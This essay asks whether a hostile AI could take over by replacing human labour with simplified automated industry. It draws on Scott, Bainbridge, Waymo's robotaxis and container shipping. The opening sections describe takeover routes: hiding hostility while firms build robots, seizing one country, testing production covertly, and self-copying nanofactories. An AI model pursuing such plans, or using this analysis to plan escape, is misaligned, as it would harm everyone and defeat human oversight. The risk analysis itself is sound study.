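As long as nobody knew that an AI was hostile, its goals might make little difference to the build-out, because companies would have their own reasons to build what it wanted. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He also doubts that governments could hold this back for long, since any country that refused the robots would fall behind others that grew richer by using them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* could therefore describe the early years of a takeover quite well, even if nobody involved meant to help with one.

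An AI might also gain control of a government first. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes power in one country by manipulating and cooperating with people, builds a large robotic infrastructure there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. The scenario is meant to work even if vastly superhuman intelligence is impossible.

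A company stops automating when the remaining workers cost less than the machines that would replace them, and Binder expects that to happen with some of the blind repair work. To be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, an AI that intended to get rid of people would need machines for even the last few per cent of tasks, including those that people do cheaply and well. If people do only one task in 20, a friendly economy can grow twentyfold, but once those people are gone, the same task can halt production. People who understood what was happening could also cause breakdowns on purpose.

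The AI would have to find out whether its economy worked before depending on it. An essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that much of the knowledge in the supply chain is local and illegible, and that an AI could be confident of replacing it only after trying. If it killed everyone before such a test, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. A convincing test would be hard to hide, because mines, power stations and chip plants would have to run for a long time with no people in them. But it might not look suspicious if many companies were trying to do the same thing to save on wages.

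Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think an AI might avoid human industry altogether. Yudkowsky had earlier said on the Bankless podcast, according to a transcript, that a mind working 10,000 times as fast as a human one would not be content to act through slow human hands and would want fast infrastructure of its own. An online supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, describes what that infrastructure might be. Algae are already solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes are molecular machines that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could use ribosomes to make better tools, and eventually tiny factories that copied themselves every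 hour from sunlight and air and joined together to form things as large as power plants.

Such a factory would be the most extreme simplification, with one kind of machine in place of Binder's 402 industries. It would have no mines to run and no technicians to replace, and all the know-how would be in the design. Algae show that a factory can copy itself from very simple inputs. They are weaker evidence that anyone could design a better one quickly, since evolution took an enormous number of trials to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution is a poor designer, because it can keep only changes that are useful at every step, whereas an engineer can plan several changes together. They think the problem mainly requires thinking, and they do not expect the experiments to take long. AI Impacts assumes the opposite about supply chains, and no one has built anything close enough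 to such a factory to show who is right.

The book's takeover story does not use this technology, and its writers say their case does not depend on it. Another supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, describes a slower route in which companies build AI into more and more of the economy and fix its faults as they appear, until the AIs could exclude people if they acted together. By then, companies would have tested most of the machinery in ordinary use, but only with people on hand to fix whatever went wrong.

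## Scott's case that simplified systems depend on what they destroy

The people who fix whatever goes wrong are central to Scott's argument in *Seeing Like a State*. If every simplified system needs such people, an AI that replaced the existing economy with a simpler one would get rid of people it needed.

Scott makes three claims that readers often conflate: a simplified description always leaves out things that matter; a formal order, such as a rulebook or a city plan, relies on informal practices that nobody wrote into it; and imposing the description on people destroys those practices. One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A road map leaves out nearly everything about the countryside, but drivers can still use it to reach their destination. An omission harms a plan only if the plan relies on what was left out, and even then the plan may survive if people keep supplying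 it unofficially.

### Omission, dependence and destruction

To show what plans omit, Scott imagines two maps of a planned neighbourhood. One shows the streets, the buildings and the routes that planners provided between homes, workplaces and shops. The other, like a time-lapse photograph, traces everywhere people go as they push prams, walk dogs, visit friends or take a short cut home. Scott accepts that any analysis needs some abstraction, so omitting these movements does not by itself count against the plan.

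Scott calls formal order "parasitic on informal processes", and his main evidence is the work-to-rule strike. In such a strike, workers stay at their posts, obey every regulation and do only what their job descriptions require, and production slows sharply or stops. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes heavy equipment, workers gave up the faster methods they had worked out for themselves and went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

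A work-to-rule strike is close to an experiment, since the workers, machines and rules stay the same and only the improvisation disappears. It probably exaggerates how much the work depends on improvisation, because strikers want to cause delay and can choose the most obstructive reading of each rule.

Scott also cites a study of two East German factories before 1989, which had to meet quotas with old machines, poor materials and too few spare parts. Each relied on two employees of modest rank. One improvised repairs and made the raw materials go further. The other drove round the country in a car full of soap powder, cosmetics and wine, bartering for parts that official channels could not supply in time. Neither job appeared in the official table of organisation.

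His largest example is Brasília, the capital that Brazil built on empty state land in the late 1950s. The architects followed the doctrines of Le Corbusier, who wanted cities to keep homes, work and traffic apart. They grouped near-identical apartment blocks into units of about 360 homes, each with its own nursery and primary school, and reserved the roads for motor traffic. They also assumed that the more than 60,000 construction workers would leave the finished city to the civil servants. Instead, the workers squatted on nearby land, then organised to demand services and legal title. By 1980, 75 per cent of Brasília's population lived in settlements that the planners had not anticipated, while the planned city had less than half of its projected 557,000 people. Many poor residents commuted long distances to the centre, and many rich ones built neighbourhoods of houses and private clubs.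 Scott argues that the orderly centre could hardly have existed without the unplanned city around it.

Brasília is good evidence that the planned city needed people the plan left out. It is weaker evidence about metis, because a planner could have solved much of the problem by building more cheap houses. The East German fixers are a better example of skill that no plan could easily have included.

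Scott does not regret every loss of such skill. Nobody with matches needs to light a fire with flint, and people with washing machines gladly give up scrubbing clothes on stones. But some of the losses were deliberate. The engineer Frederick Taylor wanted managers to collect workers' traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules, leaving each worker with a small part of the job. Following the economist Stephen Marglin, Scott argues that factory owners wanted control as well as efficiency. An owner might choose a less productive method if it let him keep more of the profit.

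People who spend years in narrow, planned surroundings may also become less resourceful, and so come to need the supervision their planners assumed they needed. Soon after 1989, Soviet farm specialists complained that collectivisation had made peasants this way. A woman from Novosibirsk replied that rural people could not have survived collectivisation without initiative.

Her reply fits Scott's cases rather well. Brasília and the East German factories kept going because informal practice survived alongside the plan. Scott predicts practical failure where planners come close to suppressing that practice completely. A planner could avoid this failure by leaving the practice alone, as beekeepers leave the bees to make honey, or by changing the work so that it no longer needs the practice.

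Scott describes something close to the latter in contract chicken farming. A company supplies the chicks and feed, specifies the building and the timetable, and buys back the birds after about six weeks. Because the company made the farms alike from the start, one specialist can inspect a hundred of them with a checklist. This is Autor's environmental control applied to a farm. Scott objects that the farmer carries the risk and has little more say over the working day than an assembly-line worker. He does not suggest that the method fails to produce chickens, though it still needs a farmer in every shed.

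### Why Scott thinks better rules would not be enough

Strikers can stop a factory by obeying its rulebook, and Scott argues that a better rulebook would not solve the problem. Borrowing from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, he says that the rules of a craft are only a summary of it. A person can know them all and still be unable to do the work, because knowing when and how to apply them is a further skill. Any rule about when to apply them would also take skill to apply. Scott compares the rules of a craft with those of grammar. Children learn to speak by imitation and error, and grammarians write down the rules afterwards.

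Metis is also local. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general principles of navigation, but usually hands over to a harbour pilot near a major port. The pilot knows that port's sandbars, currents and traffic, and much of this knowledge would be useless elsewhere.

Some work begins only after things have gone wrong. Scott contrasts a clerk, whose surroundings an employer can arrange in detail in advance, with Red Adair, whose team travelled the world putting out oil-well fires. Scott writes that Adair "cannot simplify his environment in order to apply a cookie-cutter solution". An oil company could reduce the number of fires by designing safer wells, but it would still need someone like Adair when a well caught fire.

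These arguments show that experience often has to come before rules, but they don't show that what people learn from experience can never be turned into rules. Scott retells a medical-school story about a doctor who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not explain how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks and realised that he was unconsciously picking up a slight tremor of the eyes. Scott stresses that only long practice could have uncovered the tremor. That may be true, but once it became a recognised symptom, any doctor could look for it without having to rediscover it.

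His account of machine tools is also out of date. Scott describes an attempt to run them from programmed instructions, which he says failed because the designers had not allowed for the adjustments machinists make for wear, temperature and uneven material. One operator complained that all the machines could do automatically was "produce scrap". Computer-controlled machine tools have since become standard in machine shops, although people usually still set them up.

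Scott wrote before systems that learn from examples became common. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell points out that a large language model simplifies the text it learns from but is not a rule. So it isn't techne, Scott's term for knowledge that people can set out completely in rules and principles, and Farrell doesn't think it is metis either. He leaves open whether such models can capture tacit knowledge better than the planners' formulas did, and Scott's argument against rulebooks doesn't settle it. Scott's point about the harbour pilot still applies, since a learning system would also need experience of the particular harbour.

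### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Skill can also disappear from a workplace without anyone trying to suppress it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who regards human operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

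An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. When the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong, and the task takes more skill than usual. The operator also has to work out what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this.

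Watching is difficult too. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers gave a decision to a computer because people were not good enough at it, an operator is badly placed to judge whether the computer has got it right.

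Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand. The next generation would never have that experience. A plant might therefore work well for years after it was automated, and its owners might conclude that it no longer needed the old skills, even though it was still using them.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators. But a simulator cannot include a fault nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover everything. Like Scott, she saw that somebody has to fill the gaps in the procedures. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions fall short. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. *The ironies of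 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" in her sense, for a solution that makes a problem worse, and extends the idea to training, procedures and design.

Many of these difficulties arise because people remain as the backup. A monitoring program does not get bored, and an AI could store a skill for years without practising it, although the plant might change in the meantime. Other difficulties would remain in a plant with no people. Designers' mistakes can be a major source of trouble, and automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Bainbridge argued that engineers should provide a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, rather than rely on people. If they could not, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the process.

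### Four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that the worst disasters require four conditions together. Officials must be able to reorder society and nature administratively, using simplifications such as the land register. They must hold a high-modernist ideology, by which he means an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. An authoritarian state must be willing and able to force the design on people. And civil society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. Simplification alone is not enough to cause a disaster, in his view, and states use the same methods to run public health programmes and pensions.

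In *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), the philosopher Daniel Little reads Scott as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. He quotes a passage in which Scott lists only three elements, treating the ideology as part of the ambition to order society.

An AI that had taken control of a country would meet most of these conditions. It could record and reorganise what it governed in far more detail than any ministry, and could force its plans on people. Organised resistance would be weak, or absent if the AI had killed everyone.

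It is less clear whether an AI would share the high modernists' ideology. They tended to judge a farm or a city by whether it looked orderly, often from above, and an AI has no obvious reason to care about that. It might still trust its own models too much. Scott's one-sentence explanation of the failures is that the planners greatly overestimated their own intelligence and underestimated that of their subjects. A superintelligent AI could correctly believe that it was cleverer than everyone else and still be wrong about a particular harbour.

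Scott advises planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, expect surprises and assume that people who join later will improve the design. An AI could follow most of this advice without caring about anyone. For example, it could test a new kind of factory on a small scale while keeping the old one running. But taking over the world would be a large step and very hard to undo.

These conditions explain how planners come to impose a bad scheme. Scott explains separately why such schemes fail, so an AI might meet all four conditions and still get the results it intended from the economy it ran. But if it crushed resistance, it would lose one way to learn about its mistakes. Brasília gained homes for people its planners had overlooked partly because squatters could protest and politicians wanted their votes.

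### Would a system without people need informal support?

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, objected that Scott never makes clear what counts as a plan failing. If it means falling short of its keenest supporters' hopes, every plan fails. If it means people would have been better off without the plan, Scott needs to show this case by case, and Seabright thinks he treats modern scientific agriculture as a failure without doing so.

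Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France. A couple with no experience of wine-making bought it in the early 1970s and followed the advice of two professors, one an expert on wine and the other on the geology of vineyards. A French guide compared the 1978 vintage to Château Lafite. Evidently, outsiders with textbook knowledge can sometimes do without a local tradition. But the professors also said that success would take hard work and a fanatical attention to detail.

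Scott concedes that fixed routines can be exceptionally efficient as long as the task stays repetitive, stable and predictable, but he thinks such conditions are rare in human affairs. Floridi's enveloping is a way to make them more common, so the windshield robots and the dishwasher are consistent with Scott's argument. The disagreement is over how much of an economy anyone could make stable enough for such routines, and for how long.

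Scott's evidence comes from systems with people in them. A machine with a fixed program is, in a sense, always working to rule, yet the windshield robots fit the glass. People who write rules for other people can leave gaps because they expect readers to use common sense, and strikers take advantage of those gaps. An engineer programming a simple robot knows it has no common sense, so he has to close the gaps in the program or remove the situations in which they would matter. The work-to-rule strike therefore shows that factories rely on more than the rules they give their workers, but not that every possible set of rules would have to be supplemented in the same way.

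Some informal work exists because people have needs that the planners ignored. Brasília's residents missed street corners and cafés, and its builders needed somewhere to live. A system without people would have neither these problems nor strikes. Other informal work exists because materials vary, parts wear out and deliveries fail to arrive. One machine operator whom Scott quotes compared the old machines in his plant to a car that pulls to the right when the driver brakes and won't start unless the driver pumps the gas in a certain way. Machines would develop such quirks even if no people were there. An AI would have to replace the machines before the quirks mattered, or have something on site that could learn to handle them.

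That something could be another AI. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, argues that Scott's main points are really Hayek's. But Hayek's "man on the spot" need not be human. Horning expects people to develop new local knowledge around today's AI systems to make them seem to work, and AIs looking after separate sites might do the same for one another. For instance, one might find its own way of coping with a worn pump. A central AI could read its records and copy the method to similar pumps. An East German fixer's contacts would have been much harder to copy. But the central AI would first have to let the local AIs depart from standard procedure, and each departure would make its standard description of the economy a little less accurate.

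## The case that adaptable machines make rebuilding unnecessary

An AI that could work out how to handle a worn pump would have less reason to redesign it. The car factories Autor describes simplified their work because their robots could not adapt. If machines can increasingly handle the world as it is, simplification may have been a stage suited to limited machines. An AI could then run roads, kitchens and mines without changing them much.

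On this view, know-how still matters, but machines acquire it by learning. Driving is a good test because Autor used it in 2014 as an example of environmental control. The successors of the car he described now carry passengers every day.

### From invisible tracks to city streets

The Google car of 2014, which Autor likened to a train on invisible tracks, alerted its human operator when the road differed from its map. Autor's examples were an unexpected detour and a police officer directing traffic in place of a traffic signal.

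Google's project became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In late October 2026, Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with the service and 15 more due to follow. In California, the cars completed 1.53 million rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had travelled 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

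Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the cars work. One part of the system combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) to identify objects quickly. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare or new scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the next lane is clear, a car relying on the sensors alone might drive past, but this second part can prompt it to turn round. The system then predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and plans a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

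The company also uses AI to search its driving records for mistakes and generate better responses, which it tests in simulation before updating the cars. Simulation also allows practice at rare events, such as meeting an elephant (Waymo, 2026). But the company holds that no amount of simulation can replace what the cars encounter when they drive themselves.

Waymo still maps a new area before its cars start work there, recording lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks. According to Waymo (2020), staff did this by driving down every street. If the map shows that a car on a side road has a stop sign, and the sensors show that the car is going too fast to stop, the taxi can react sooner than it could without the map.

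The bigger change is in how much work a new city requires. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares its cars' performance in each city with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. It reports that these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, though it takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless cars would soon start carrying employees in four more cities. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that by 2 September the company was opening the service to the public in three of them.

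This is evidence against a strong version of Scott's point about harbour pilots. If each new city needs fewer adjustments than the last, much of what looks like local knowledge of driving must be general knowledge that transfers between cities. However, the company does not say how many adjustments it made, and American cities have similar signs, signals and road markings because officials standardised them long ago. London and Tokyo, where Waymo also plans to operate, will be harder tests.

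So the robotaxis have adapted to existing surroundings, but ones that earlier generations had already simplified for human drivers.

### Roadworks and remote helpers

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all the traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had stopped them for more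 than two months earlier in the year. It had also recalled thousands of cars after some drove past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

These incidents closely resemble Autor's two examples from 2014, the detour and the police officer. In the twelve years since, the cars have become very good at ordinary driving, but temporary changes made by people can still cause them to fail. The trouble arose on freeways, even though these are in some ways the simplest roads, with no crossings and hardly any pedestrians. Roadworks make freeways temporarily more complicated, and a car travelling at freeway speed has less time to detect the change.

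Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff. Hubbard reports that these staff assisted cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every 100 rides or once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. This is far less labour than a driver in every taxi, but it means the service is not self-sufficient. Remote staff interpret scenes rather than do physical work, so a more capable AI could probably take over their job without any change to the roads.

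### Humanoid robots

A robot with arms, legs and hands could in principle use existing stairs, doors and tools, so its owner would not need to rebuild anything. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots were "not very useful right now".

Cotra thinks the main problem with robots is their control software, not their bodies, and expects the automation of physical work to follow the same path as the automation of mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with special-purpose methods. Much later, broad training produced systems that could write essays, answer questions and program, all at about the same time. On this analogy, Waymo's cars are an intermediate case, since they handle a wide range of situations but can only drive. General-purpose robots would then take on the many obscure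 supply-chain tasks that wouldn't be worth automating one by one.

Timothy Lee, the journalist on the other side of the debate, doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. A robot must use exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. If its elbow motor wears out after a week, it costs too much to keep running. He adds that for most tasks a simpler robot already exists that is cheaper and tougher, and can do 90 per cent of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A humanoid that could fetch the box itself would have to cost less than the simpler robot and the person combined.

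He also compares humanoids with Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which he saw on a university campus six years earlier. The delivery robots seemed to work well and needed no major breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere. Humanoids are therefore much weaker evidence than robotaxis that adaptable machines make rebuilding unnecessary. Waymo's cars already carry passengers at scale, while the usefulness of humanoids is mostly a forecast.

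### Kitchens, walls and parking spaces

An adaptable machine may still work better in a place designed for it, as George C. Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, argues in an August 2026 essay. He expects machines to get their own buildings, software and websites, which would replace or supplement those that people use. He also thinks robots shaped for their tasks will probably outnumber humanoids.

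His main example comes from Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber, who now runs the robotics business Atoms. Kalanick argues that a specialised robot could be the best way of "making 1,000 pancakes an hour", while a humanoid would struggle. This would be true however intelligent the humanoid was, because even a brilliant cook with two hands and a frying pan would be slower than a machine with a row of hotplates.

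CloudKitchens, a subsidiary of Atoms, is simplifying restaurant cooking in two steps. It first rented out delivery-only kitchens, where supplies came in at a loading dock on one side and drivers collected meals on the other. This removed the dining room, with its waiters and unpredictable guests, while human cooks still made the food. The company is now converting these kitchens for robots. George Lee gives no figures for the kitchens' output or costs, so the example shows that an investor is putting money into this approach, but not yet that the kitchens are profitable.

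At a Walmart store in the Dallas area, workers have cut openings in the walls so that staff can load Zipline delivery drones directly from the sales floor. The drones previously picked up their loads at free-standing posts outside. Their ability to find their way to customers made it worth changing the building, much as a robot's ability to repair machinery makes it worth paying for fittings that machines can connect.

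Self-driving cars could lead to similar changes. George Lee writes that parking takes up roughly 22 per cent of the land in cities of over a million people. A self-driving car can drop off a passenger and go on to its next job or wait somewhere cheaper, so a city might need fewer parking spaces in its centre. It might also narrow its roads. These changes would mostly benefit people, who would get wider pavements and more room for buildings, and the cars could operate without them. But Las Vegas airport has already given autonomous vehicles their own pick-up zones, according to Waymo, which is a cheap way to reduce confusion at a terminal.

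### Software and websites built for agents

Software costs much less to rebuild than a street. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence, can use websites made for people. George Lee likens the early ones to grandparents learning to use Amazon in 1999, clicking hesitantly and often choosing the wrong command. Such an agent has to find the right button among pictures and menus, press it, wait for the page to change and check the result. If the button moves, the agent has to find it again.

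An application programming interface, or API, avoids most of this. It is a set of defined commands that one program can use to request data or actions from another. An agent buying a lamp can send the product code, quantity and address, and get back a confirmation in a fixed format. Like the rails in the parcel example, the API removes variation before the agent has to deal with it. George Lee expects more "headless" software, built to give agents this kind of access, with little effort spent on screens for people. He adds that agents also benefit from plain-text guides to what a service can do.

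George Lee quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people as a source of online traffic. That gives website owners a reason to cater for agents, but it doesn't show how much the agents gain. Lee doesn't provide success rates or costs for the same agent doing the same tasks through a human web page and through an API. He bases his argument that APIs are better on how the two methods work. This is persuasive for routine purchases, but less so for unusual requests, because an API offers only what its designer thought to include. An agent that can also read the ordinary page can find information the API may omit, such as a notice that deliveries stop over Christmas.

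David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, applies a similar argument to whole organisations in *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, a talk introduced by his colleague Yash Lara. He describes three stages. AI first speeds up individual tasks, such as writing a summary. It then takes over routine tasks, but leaves in place the forms, approvals and queues that people designed for one another. In the last stage, people redesign the process around what AI does well, such as working on many things at once and monitoring them continuously.

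Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour to assess and then waits 72 hours for a manager's approval. An AI that assesses it in a minute cuts the total only from 73 hours to just over 72. A faster AI would save less than another minute, so any further large saving has to come from changing the approval process. This is a good reason to expect redesign to become more valuable as machines improve.

Rothschild thinks most gains so far come from the first stage and the beginning of the second. He expects the largest gains to come from the last stage, but doesn't estimate their size. He thinks the main obstacles are organisational rather than technical. Organisations would have to give agents real authority, decide who is accountable for mistakes, and reward people for replacing systems that already work. An AI that controlled an organisation could ignore many of these obstacles, but it would also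 lose the checks that some approvals provide.

### Moving decisions to the centre

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of headquarters and local managers, AI copes with variety in another way. The centre learns what each café manager knows and then directs them all, without making the cafés alike. In the first route to central control, already described, AI turns local knowledge into something that can be stored and moved. In the second, AI increases how much information the centre can process.

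To show the effect of processing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model from two managers to N and assume that headquarters can process the assets of only K of them. As before, λ is the gain from coordination and α is the share of a manager's productivity that survives without headquarters. The parties split what they produce according to the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which they might join. This gives a weight of Φ = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) to what one manager and headquarters can produce together, and ½ to what a manager can produce alone.

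Let v be the extra output from a manager's effort when that manager works with headquarters and one asset. Adding up the managers' incentives, and leaving out the part that is the same whoever owns the assets, gives

central ownership: KΦλv

local ownership: N(Φ + α/2)v.

Central ownership gives the stronger incentives when the first quantity is larger. Dividing both by KΦv and substituting for Φ gives the condition

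λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and enough capacity for both, this reduces to the earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3α. For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, if headquarters can process only 25 cafés, λ must be about 4.8, so coordination would have to make effort nearly five times as productive. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can process 50 cafés, and to 1.2 if it can process all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can take in longer documents, work faster and look up relevant facts in large stores of data.

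The historical examples depend on simplification as well as processing power. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a central computer that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Neither company had anything like today's AI, but their shops sold standard products, so a modest computer could handle many shops.

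One could add this to the model by giving headquarters a total capacity C, of which each site uses b, so that K = C/b. Making the sites more alike lowers b, and better AI raises C. Halving b has the same effect as doubling C, and doing both lets headquarters handle four times as many sites. But K cannot usefully exceed N. Once an AI can process every site as it is, making the sites more alike no longer helps it direct them, although it might still make them cheaper to build or repair.

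Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local even if AI made all of them. Messages take time, connections fail, and nobody can foresee every situation a local system might have to handle. Rare cases are especially hard because there is little data to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this difficulty to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples. Waymo's record on ordinary driving supports them, but its trouble with roadworks suggests that rare cases can take much longer to master.

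### When adaptability replaces redesign

Adaptability can make rebuilding more or less worthwhile. The parcel hall where 5 per cent of parcels were exceptions lost money because each exception cost $50. If an adaptable robot could handle each one for $10, the hall would save an average of $1.50 a parcel and eventually pay for itself.

But the same robot might work well in the old hall too. If it cut the new hall's saving on an ordinary parcel from $2 to 40 cents, the new hall would lose 10 cents a parcel, and its owner would do better to keep the old one. More adaptable machines make redesign more worthwhile when they mainly get better at exceptions, and less worthwhile when they get better at ordinary work in existing surroundings. If AI also makes design and construction cheaper, more rebuilding becomes worthwhile.

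In city driving, adaptability mostly substitutes for rebuilding, because a robotaxi company could not rebuild streets that thousands of other people use. Making pancakes and filling online orders are better candidates for redesign, because the work repeats and one owner controls the surroundings. Even there, some adaptability helps with whatever the designer did not foresee. Warehouse robots that leave their fenced areas also combine redesign with adaptability.

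With adaptable machines, an AI trying to run an economy could keep existing mines and factories going while it built simpler ones, so it would not have to simplify everything before it could do without people. The machines would still have to handle the old plants' worst exceptions, and judging by the freeways, they may learn to do that last.

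## How long it took to rebuild ports and factories around new machines

The histories of the shipping container and the factory electric motor suggest how long it could take an AI to replace old plants with simpler ones. Both inventions worked almost at once, but most of the gains came later, after people had rebuilt ships, ports and factories to suit them.

### How a steel box replaced the docker's skill

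In the early 1950s, people handled nearly every piece of cargo on a general freighter. Dockers packed industrial goods, food, clothing and chemicals together to fill the ship while keeping it seaworthy, according to Slices of Blue Sky's *Book Review* of a history of the container.

Heavy goods usually went at the bottom, but a ship with too much weight low down rolls violently. Coffee couldn't lie next to anything that smelled, and goods for the first port had to be within reach. A ship's officer might draw up a plan, but the gang in the hold still had to fit a different mixture of sacks, drums and crates against the curved side of the hull on each voyage, and wedge them with timber so that they wouldn't shift in a storm.

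Each of a container's eight corners has a steel fitting with holes in it. A crane lowers a frame onto the four top fittings, pins on the frame drop into the holes and turn 90 degrees, and the crane can then lift the box. The same fittings lock the container to a lorry, a rail wagon or another container. In a stack, the corner posts carry the weight, so the walls can be thin. Below deck, vertical steel guides hold the boxes in place. The crane driver makes the same movements whether a box contains shoes or motor parts. In terms of Ashby's law, the box absorbs nearly all the variety of the cargo before the cargo reaches the crane.

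Workers at a factory or an inland warehouse now pack the container and brace the goods inside. This takes some of the docker's old skill, though the space is rectangular and the contents often have a single destination. A planner then decides where each container goes on the ship. By 2008, the largest ships carried containers 15 or 20 abreast and six or seven high on deck, with a similar arrangement below, according to INFORMS (2008), a society for operations research. The planner has to keep heavy containers low, avoid burying those for the next port, and put refrigerated ones near power sockets. Dockers faced a similar problem with loose cargo, but containers come in standard sizes, so a computer can do much of the planning. USMX's *Master Contract*, which covers dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts, assigns this planning to clerks, along with correcting the computer files that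 describe how a ship is loaded.

### From one ship to a world standard

On 26 April 1956, the trucking magnate Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker, the Ideal X, from Newark to Houston with 58 aluminium boxes on board. The boxes were trailer bodies without their wheels. They did not yet stack, and each sat in its own slot on a raised deck and went onto a new set of wheels in Houston, according to Make Tech Easier. Loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton at the time, while loading the Ideal X cost 15.8 cents a ton, according to figures from the economist Marc Levinson repeated by Hicks in *Innovations in transportation*. This 97 per cent fall is in loading costs alone, which exclude the cost of packing and buying the boxes.

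One company could do this alone with a second-hand ship. Levinson, in *The Box* (2006), describes another decade of struggle and enormous spending before most of the industry followed. Some parts of the transport system took even longer.

| Part of the system | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Holds with vertical guides for stacks of containers | 1957 |
| Cranes | First shore crane designed for containers, at Alameda, California | 1959 |
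| Labour | Payments to American dockworkers in return for accepting containers and new methods | from 1960 |
| Ports | Long quays with open yards in place of narrow piers and sheds, as at Elizabeth, New Jersey | from 1962 |
| Boxes | International standards for dimensions and corner fittings | 1968–70 |
| Law | More freedom for American railways and shipping lines to agree rates with customers | 1980–84 |
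| Rail | Regular American trains with containers stacked two high | 1984 |

Agreeing on a standard container took so long because companies had already invested in different ones. McLean's firm, Sea-Land, used 35-foot containers, while Matson, which served Hawaii, used 24-foot ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on a standard in 1961 and settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which suited neither company. Sea-Land gave up the patent rights to its corner fitting, and in 1965 the ISO's delegates chose a modified version, which engineers then had to strengthen. The ISO published its standard for dimensions in 1968 and the one for corner fittings in 1970, 14 years after the Ideal X sailed.

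A single powerful customer could move much faster. In 1967, with military cargo piling up in Vietnam's ports, the American armed forces hired Sea-Land. The company brought its own cranes and trucks, and its container ships were calling at Cam Ranh Bay before the end of the year. According to the publisher's summary of Levinson's *The Box*, this success finally persuaded the rest of the world of the container's potential.

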